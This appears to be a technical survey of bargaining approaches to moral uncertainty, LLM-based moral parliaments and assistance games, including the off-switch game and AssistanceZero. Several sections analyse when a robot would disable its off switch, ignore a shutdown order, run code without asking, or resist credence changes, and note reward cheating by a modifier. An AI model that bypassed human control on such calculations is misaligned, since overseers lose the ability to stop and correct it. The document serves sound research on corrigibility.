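where $u_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ under theory $i$ and $p_i$ is the credence in that theory. The exponents have a simple interpretation in terms of delegates. If 60 delegates share one theory and 40 share another, multiplying all 100 delegates' gains together raises one gain to the power 60 and the other to the power 40. This ranks options in the same way as the powers 0.6 and 0.4.

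Like Nash voting and variance voting, the formula does not need a common scale, because rescaling a theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor. Adding a constant to a theory's scores has no effect, because subtracting the disagreement score cancels the constant. Splitting a theory into two identical copies also makes no difference, since $x^{0.2}x^{0.2} = x^{0.4}$.

In the double trolley problem, suppose the two theories have equal credence and, if bargaining fails, the choice between their preferred options, pushing and doing nothing, is random. The disagreement point is then −5.5 for utilitarianism and −2 for deontology.

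| | Gain under utilitarianism | Gain under deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 4.5 | −2 |
| Switch | 3.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | −4.5 | 2 |

Only switching leaves both theories better off, so the agent switches. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options, but adding a small chance of pushing or doing nothing would lower the product here.

#### The choice of disagreement point

Real negotiators can usually say what will happen if talks fail, but moral theories do not really negotiate, so a designer has to choose the disagreement point. The paper considers several candidates, including the random choice just described, the worst available score under each theory, and an outside standard such as doing nothing. They lead to different decisions in the trolley problem:

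| Disagreement point | Decision at equal credence | Credences in utilitarianism at which the agent always switches |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between favourites | Switch | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Worst score under each theory | Switch | 0.25 to 0.89 |
| Doing nothing | Do nothing | None |

Outside the ranges in the top two rows, the agent uses a lottery between switching and one of the other options. The random choice gives a narrower range because it counts credence twice, once in the disagreement point and once in the exponents.

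If disagreement means doing nothing, deontology already has its best outcome and cannot gain from any agreement. The agent therefore lets ten people die, even if its credence in deontology is only 1 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does but can still produce it. This happens when failure to agree would be much worse under the high-credence theory but hardly any worse under the low-credence theory, which gives the low-credence theory a strong bargaining position.

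#### The choice of agenda

The result also depends on which decisions the agent considers together. In one of the paper's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in common-sense morality, which score the combinations as follows, with the utilitarian score first:

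| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

When the formula is applied to each decision separately, it recommends tossing a fair coin, because there are two options and the theories disagree about them. The average score is then 0 under both theories. Considering the decisions together allows a trade in which Jenny lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. A designer can't avoid the problem by considering every decision at once, because that is as impractical here as it is for a parliament.

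#### Lotteries and compromise

Newberry and Ord argue that averaging is poorly suited to recommending compromises. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one theory and 0 under another, option B is worth 0 and 10, and a compromise C is worth 4 under both. A parliament could agree on C, but no set of weights gives C the highest average, because the better of A and B always averages at least 5.

But if lotteries are allowed, the delegates should reject C, because a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 5 on average under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a weakness of their formula. Many donors who are unsure whether to help poor people or animals want to divide their money. The formula can recommend dividing it, but it rates just as highly tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. Few of those donors would accept the coin toss instead. Kaczmarek,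 Lloyd and Plant defend the donors' intuition with a different bargaining method, which divides money between charities in proportion to credence.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, in which the theories' scores are first normalised. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

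### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which kind of compromise people find better. They asked US adults to choose among three health-policy proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
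|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | \$51 | \$1 | \$1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | \$1 | \$101 | \$101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | \$51 | \$51 | \$51 | 153 | 132,651 |

In scenarios where one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest product, participants who saw only numbers chose the highest-product proposal in 116 of 216 responses and the highest-sum proposal in 37. With a chart that showed each proposal's total as an area, the figures were 165 and 26. The chart was designed to make the sum easy to see, so its design does not explain the preference for the product. Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit.

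OpenAI's GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly. But in most conditions of the main experiment, it did no better than chance when the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, so it was probably not following either rule consistently.

These results give only weak support to bargaining between moral theories. The benefits in the example were all in dollars, and the current cost provided a natural disagreement point, while moral theories have no shared unit and no obvious disagreement point. The question also asked for the "best compromise", which may have led people towards even distributions. People can have a claim to a fair share, but it is less clear that moral theories can, because ignoring a false theory wrongs nobody.

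Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule matters. The sum and the product gave different results in 17 per cent of scenarios with randomly generated benefits, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from an existing dataset of moral dilemmas.

### Building a parliament

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets a user assign credences to worldviews, which then act as delegates and divide money between charitable projects. The user also chooses the procedure for dividing the money, and this choice can determine the outcome. In one example with four possible recipients, Nash bargaining split the money among all of them except fish. A rule that protects the worst-off worldview gave everything to chickens, and a Borda vote chose shrimp. The tool calculates each worldview's scores from a fixed description of what it values, so the delegates do not argue with each other.

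Szabo and Modgil, who showed that combining scores can produce choices every theory rejects, suggest structured dialogue as an alternative. Language models make such dialogue possible. One design, the Automated Moral Parliament, has delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. Each delegate consists of three models:

- A generator writes an answer to a moral question from the point of view of its theory.
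- A modifier edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the others.
- An evaluator scores answers between 0 and 1 by how well they fit its theory.

Each delegate's answer goes to the other delegates in turn, and their modifiers edit it. The evaluators then score the edited answers, and the one with the highest credence-weighted total wins. With three delegates, this takes three generated answers, six edits and nine scores. The delegates negotiate through the edits, and the final choice maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1.

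The designers planned to train the generators and modifiers by reinforcement learning. A modifier would earn reward for fitting its own theory, for a high total score and for producing the winning answer. It would get the bonus for winning only if its own evaluator also rated the answer highly enough, so that it could not earn the bonus with an answer that scored well with the other delegates but poorly under its own theory. The designers worried that a modifier might cheat by adding a sentence that calls the original answer immoral and recommends the modified one.

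They tested only the evaluators. They showed three chatbots, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, 40 answers that people had scored under each theory, then asked for scores on 20 new ones. The total squared error was 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. Without the examples and the separate theories, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the examples alone. Using the average of the three human scores for each answer as the score under every theory would give an error of about 2.8, so the test gives little evidence that the evaluators could tell the theories apart.

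#### Are the delegates independent?

Two delegates played by the same language model can disagree about values because their prompts assign them different theories, but they are still likely to share mistakes about the facts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an option is acceptable, as is agreement between similar reward models. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools ratings under deontology and utilitarianism from several companies' models. This may reduce the problem, but models from different developers also share many errors.

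Discussion can also change the delegates' positions. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six language models rate moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three. The groups, which discussed each dilemma and tried to reach a shared judgement, were more willing than single models to accept harm for a greater overall benefit. The models were not assigned theories to represent, so the study did not test a parliament. But if delegates shift in the same way, utilitarianism will have more influence than its credence allows.

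Training delegates to argue for assigned theories might keep them in role. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a model a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian or care ethics, and uses the model's own judgements of its arguments as the reward. The training made models more decisive but also pliable. A pliable delegate could give up its theory's position under pressure without getting anything in return.

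Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the largest bloc always won, despite the imagined lottery. Trained delegates that learn from the outcomes of votes could discover the same thing and stop compromising. A developer could avoid deceiving the delegates by rewarding each one with its average score under the lottery, whichever option the parliament adopts.

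### Using a parliament in training

A parliament can make each decision as it arises, or its verdicts can serve as the reward for training another model. The Nash product is suitable for training because its logarithm is a sum:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i \log\big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

Here $V_i(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ under theory $i$. A small change to the policy has the same effect on this objective as on a weighted sum of the scores in which theory $i$ has weight $p_i/(V_i - d_i)$. Training therefore gives more weight to a theory that has gained little. The objective is undefined if the policy leaves any theory at or below its disagreement point, so training has to start from a policy that is better than disagreement under every theory.

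As with variance voting, the finished policy behaves as if a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores were certain to be correct. At the trolley compromise, utilitarianism has a gain of 3.5 and a weight of 0.14, while deontology has a gain of 1 and a weight of 0.5.

The problem of the agenda also arises in training. If the developer applies the logarithm to the score of each answer, the reward function is fixed, and training cannot trade a loss on one question for a gain on another. If the developer applies the logarithm to the average score over all questions, training can make such trades, but the policy might then neglect a theory on one kind of question because it scores well under that theory on others.

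#### Does bargaining limit proxy exploitation?

Suppose two delegates' scoring models have equal weight, and an honest answer gains 10 points from each. A policy finds another answer that one model mistakenly gives 60 points and the other gives 1. The flawed answer has the higher average, 30.5 to 10, but the honest answer has the higher product, 100 to 60. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the scores. The logarithm reduces the benefit of a very high score from a single delegate, so a policy gains less by exploiting one delegate's mistakes.

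The protection is limited, because the flawed answer would win if the mistaken score were above 100. Like a penalty on disagreement in an ensemble, bargaining does not correct errors that the models share. A single model's error can also cause the policy to avoid a good answer, if that model wrongly scores the answer just above the disagreement point.

### Spreading credence by maximum entropy

A parliament needs credences before it can assign seats. A 2026 proposal, maximum entropy morality, would have an AI system commit itself no further than its moral evidence requires. Entropy measures how widely credences are spread:

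$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With no evidence, the entropy is highest when every theory has the same credence. When new evidence imposes a constraint, the system changes its credences as little as possible to satisfy it, measuring the change by the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$. Suppose the credences in utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system concludes from an argument that utilitarianism deserves at most 0.4. The new credences are 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24. The ratio between deontology and virtue ethics stays the same because the argument was not about their relative credence.

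The starting credences depend on how someone counts the theories. If utilitarianism and egoism are the only two, each gets 0.5. Splitting utilitarianism into ten varieties raises its total to 0.91. The proposal calls for a discount for similarity because near-identical theories could distort the result, but it provides no measure of similarity. It also leaves open what counts as moral evidence, though it suggests examples such as people's preferences, thought experiments and the history of ethics.

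Spreading credence across theories does not by itself make an averaging system cautious. To make it more cautious, the proposal suggests maximising the average logarithm of utility, which resembles the Nash product, and giving minority theories a limited number of vetoes. It also includes explicit constraints that require the system to avoid irreversible changes and preserve human oversight, rather than relying on the spread of credences to produce this behaviour.

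A parliament gives a system little reason of its own to accept correction. The system as a whole is uncertain, but each delegate acts as if its own theory were correct. If people proposed moving 20 of deontology's 40 seats to utilitarianism, the deontological delegates would expect worse decisions by their own standards and have reason to oppose the change. The utilitarian delegates would support it because it gave them more power, whether or not the people proposing it knew more about morality. A designer could bar the delegates from voting on the credences, but the system would then accept the change because of that restriction and not because of its moral uncertainty.

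## Assistance games: why an uncertain agent accepts an off switch

In an assistance game, a person's actions are evidence about the reward that the machine is trying to maximise, so a machine that needs this evidence can have its own reason to let the person stop it. In a moral parliament, by contrast, the delegates learn nothing when a person objects to their decision.

### A shared reward that only one player knows

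Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a robot. Chance first draws reward parameters $\theta$ from a prior that both players know, and only the person sees the result. At each step both players observe the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, see each other's choices, and receive the same reward:

$$r = R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

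Later papers mostly call this an assistance game. It differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in how the robot uses the reward it infers. A robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning and copied her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot and the person share one reward, which is higher when she gets her coffee, so the robot learns to make it for her.

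The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If the person ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she prefers them and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

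In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that assumed she was maximising her immediate reward, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does, would misinterpret her choice.

The paper proves that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent in which part of the state is hidden. The robot does not need to remember the whole history, because its posterior over $\theta$ contains everything relevant. If the person leaves and the robot can learn nothing more, the earlier result about averaging applies, and the robot maximises the average reward.

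### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the interaction to one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once without her approval, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth $U$.
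- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. The paper's main theorem is that waiting for such a person is never worse than either alternative, and is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

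The proof is short. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Taking averages preserves both inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better alternative. For the second part of the theorem, subtract each alternative separately. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the losses when $U$ is negative. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains when $U$ is positive. The robot's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the smaller of the two advantages:

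$$\Delta = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0) \Big\}$$

If both signs of $U$ have some probability, both terms are positive, and so is $\Delta$.

This is the standard argument for why free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. The robot chooses before learning whether the action is good on the right-hand side of the inequality, and after learning it on the left. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information, which is also why the assistant with the business plan should ask its user a question. The person's decision reveals only the sign of $U$, but that is all the robot needs to choose well.

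The uncertainty still matters after averaging over hypotheses, because whether the person presses the switch depends on which hypothesis is true. The person presses it when the action is bad and leaves it alone when the action is good. If lightning operated the switch instead, a press would carry no information about $U$, and waiting would yield some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

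Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| | Action is good (0.8) | Action is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot expects the action to do more good than harm, but it does better by letting the person stop it. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because it removes a 20 per cent chance of losing 20.

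### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person errs with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. She sometimes stops a good action and sometimes lets a bad one through. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8\,(1-e)(10) + 0.2\,e\,(-20) = 8 - 12e$$

Acting without her is still worth 4, so the robot defers only while it thinks her error rate $e$ is below one third.

The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$. The robot then defers only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to defer if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it.

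Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person lets the action go ahead is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

She is almost perfectly rational when $\beta$ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. (In inverse reward design, by contrast, a large $\beta$ meant a reliable designer.) In the worked case with $\beta = 10$, she allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth about 5.4, so the robot defers. With $\beta = 20$, the figures are 62 and 27 per cent and waiting is worth 3.9, so the robot acts without waiting.

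The paper then assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and derives a formula for the incentive to wait:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which is large when the robot is very unsure and when her decision responds strongly to how good the action is. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

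The paper's first plots show that, with a rational person, this incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the mean of $U$ moves away from zero in either direction. In the worked case, $U$ has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives an incentive of about 3.1. Halving the standard deviation reduces the incentive to 0.9, and a standard deviation of 2 reduces it to 0.02. That is still positive, as the theorem requires, but even a small chance of human error would outweigh it.

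Further plots vary the person's reliability, and each marks where waiting stops being the robot's best choice. Past that boundary, the robot is confident and the person is erratic, so the robot acts if it expects the action to be good and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad. If the mean of the robot's belief about the action's value is exactly zero, waiting is best however erratic the person is, because the robot has no better guess for her to overrule.

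Refusing to defer is sometimes the right behaviour. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. By the same calculation, a car that badly underestimated a competent adult's judgement would ignore her.

A designer might try to get more deference by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. The paper tests this in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy observation of the customer's preference. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, but the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

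### Later versions of the proof

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about bell curves and the particular form of noise. They treat a mistake as a move by chance. With some probability the person maximises her real utility, and otherwise she maximises its exact opposite. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average gain $g$ if it is good, its average loss $b$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

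$$p\,g\,r_g \;-\; (1-p)\,b\,(1-r_b)$$

(The printed theorem has $r_b$ in the last bracket, but its proof gives the version here.) In the worked case this equals $8r_g - 4(1-r_b)$, or $8 - 12e$ when both error rates are $e$.

A robot that already expects its action to do good can lose by waiting for approval only if the supervisor sometimes blocks good actions. If a careless supervisor approves every good action and some bad ones, waiting is worth between 4 and 8, so it is never worse than acting, which is worth 4. If an overcautious supervisor blocks every bad action and more than half of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 4, and the robot has reason to bypass the supervisor.

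Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to represent human error as a person sometimes minimising her own utility. They also point out that the robot in that model never learns the person's preferences. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Her choices are noisy because she has trouble telling similar options apart. The robot uses them to compute a posterior over her utility function, then decides whether to implement a new option, keep the existing one or let her decide.

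They prove that if the person's choices are noisy, a robot with no uncertainty about her utility never defers. Uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference, since the robot must also expect her judgement to be good enough. They reach similar conclusions for a person with several competing utilities, and they expect the robot to defer more to such a person because several utilities are harder to learn than one.

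In 1,000 simulated runs, the researchers gave robots 30 noisy comparisons each and tried four ways of learning from them. A robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. Robots using the other three methods, which kept a posterior, made broadly similar decisions.

The off-switch argument therefore applies only if the system keeps its distribution over rewards when it chooses actions. A policy trained on a reward model or on an ensemble's combined score does not keep one.

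These proofs concern a single decision. In the original game, the switch is also the robot's only source of information about the reward, so a robot that disables it cannot learn what the person wants some other way before deciding. The result can change if the game is repeated, feedback is burdensome to provide, or the priors are wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies private information, which can also change the result.

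### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Their method also dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, most experiments involved about ten possible rewards or fewer.

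In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. Their algorithms come close to earning at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. They prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game.

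Particular games can be much easier than the worst case. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person sees a plan of the house. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location can hold one of ten block types (including air), so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the grid and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

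#### How the algorithm works

The researchers first tried PPO, which produced an assistant that could build a house when it knew the plan but helped little when it did not. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, and the reward was very noisy because it also depended on what the person did, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and how much reward it earns, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

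- which actions are worth considering
- how much reward to expect in future
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

The search uses the last output to simulate the person's moves. It estimates the reward for each imagined step by averaging over the possible plans:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

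Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the imagined step. Because $h'$ includes the person's simulated move, the beliefs change during the search, and the assistant can take into account what it is about to learn. Suppose a block has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Placing it now is worth 0.2 on average. If the person's next moves will show whether it belongs there, waiting is worth 0.6, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The robot in the off-switch game proposes its action and waits because of the same comparison.

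#### Results with simulated people

The first tests paired each assistant with a model trained to imitate human players, on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's building actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

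Switching off the search after training made no real difference, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets the same amount for a correct block, whoever places it.

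An assistant also needs a good model of the people it will work with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed people play to maximise reward predicted their actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that combined imitation with some planning produced the best ones. The first part of the off-switch theorem assumes that the person is rational, and in this study that assumption made training worse even in a game with a clear goal.

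The researchers used one of the better human models to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what a person would build next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other then learned to copy an expert human assistant, which resembles the fine-tuning that chatbots receive before RLHF. These two assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. AssistanceZero also reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179, while the other two saved only four or five. The researchers did not test RLHF itself, because a single Minecraft action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation.

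#### The study with people

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They did not know which assistant they were working with. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the average was 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

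Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. It had treated the correction as evidence about the plan, as an uncertain agent should under the theory. But the game had no off switch, so the study did not test whether the assistant would let someone shut it down.

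### Assistants built on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden parameters would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and a second would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the assistant would not see the description, it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the score would come from the second model.

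That removes one way of exploiting the reward. But the judge's verdict is itself a proxy reward, so the assistant could learn to produce conversations that the judge wrongly marks as successful. Being unsure which task the user has in mind does not protect against this, since the same trick might work for every task.

So far, researchers have mainly applied assistance games to language models at the point of use, without training the assistant in the game. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that nobody can list a user's possible goals in advance. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. The system keeps a set of possible goals written in ordinary language. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the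 rest in pairs to estimate which are most probable. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, this matched users' preferences better than methods that did not track goals, although the researchers do not claim it is optimal.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to calculate whether a question is worth asking. REVOIR writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

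On a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, and relied on the corrections instead, as one would expect from a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

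These tests used language models to simulate users. People checked a sample of the simulated users' judgements and agreed with 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. Real users may be less consistent, and the value of waiting depends on how reliable the user is.

Developers can also train an assistant to leave decisions to people without inferring a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish tasks themselves when they should hand over control. They instead train a model to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. Such an assistant does not need several hypotheses about the user's reward,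 so any deference it shows has a different source than in the off-switch game.

### A building plan is not a set of values

AssistanceZero shows that a system can act well while unsure which of an enormous number of goals is right, but all those goals are arrangements of blocks. The training program contains the correct plan for every house and scores each move against it. The person can also see the plan, so when she removes a block she is very likely to be right. Everyone involved also agrees on what counts as a finished house.

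The language-model systems represent uncertainty about a wider range of things, including tastes and intentions, but these are still facts about what one user wants. The off-switch theorem likewise defines $U$ as the value of the action to the person who holds the switch. If she wants to hide a fee from her customers, a robot that proposes hiding it and waits for her response will get her approval, which resolves all of the robot's uncertainty.

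A designer could instead let $U$ be how good the action is under whichever moral theory is correct. The algebra would stay the same, but the person would no longer know $U$. Her decision would be evidence about $U$ only to the extent that her moral judgement was reliable, and the error rate $e$ would have to include her moral mistakes as well as her slips. In the worked case, the robot defers only if it thinks she is wrong less than a third of the time. Nobody can measure that error rate by checking her decisions against the correct values, so the robot would have to take it from its prior.

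## Wrong priors and the problem of fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game makes a single decision and can ask a person about it without penalty. She knows everything that matters to the decision, and the robot's prior includes the truth. Under these assumptions, waiting for a rational person's answer is never worse than acting without it. A real assistant would make many decisions, take up people's time with its questions, know things they do not, and depend on a prior that its designers could get wrong.

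### Many rounds and costly questions

According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Freedman and Gleave relaxed two of these premises in 2022: the single round and the free feedback. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions. One loses 1 point per round and the other gains 1, but the robot does not know this. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, because her order reveals that the action is bad, and shutting down, worth 0, is better than losing a point. With 99 rounds left, it does better to sit idle instead of shutting down, then propose the other action in the next round. Even if it gives that action only a 1 per cent chance of being good, idling is worth 0.99 on average.

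The robot ignores the order because "shut down" is the person's only way to reject a proposal. A third reply, "wait", lets her reject one action and keep the robot running. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", a robot that trusts her judgement concludes that nothing it could do would help, and it obeys.

This repair relies more heavily on the person's judgement. When she decides whether to shut the robot down, she must now judge everything it might do in the remaining rounds, and people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions. The earlier robot, whose action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, defers only while it thinks she errs less than a third of the time. A long enough plan could raise her error rate above that limit.

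Asking the person about small steps keeps her error rate down but requires more questions. Acting without her is worth 4 and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 8, so the robot asks as long as a question reduces the value by less than 4. If the chance of harm were 1 per cent, asking would gain only 0.2, and the robot would act alone whenever a question reduced the value by more than that.

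In the off-switch game, acting without asking counts as bypassing the person. But few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug, and a robot that doesn't ask may still stop when told to. Refusing an explicit order, as in the 100-round game, is a more serious failure.

### When the assistant knows something the person does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the single round, the free feedback and the rational person, but gives each player some private information. In its main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which one it suits. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it has these values:

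| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running code. A person with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average, and a person with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code written for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code written for 2.0. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person because she doesn't know which version the code was written for, and if she has 1.0 she would refuse code that works.

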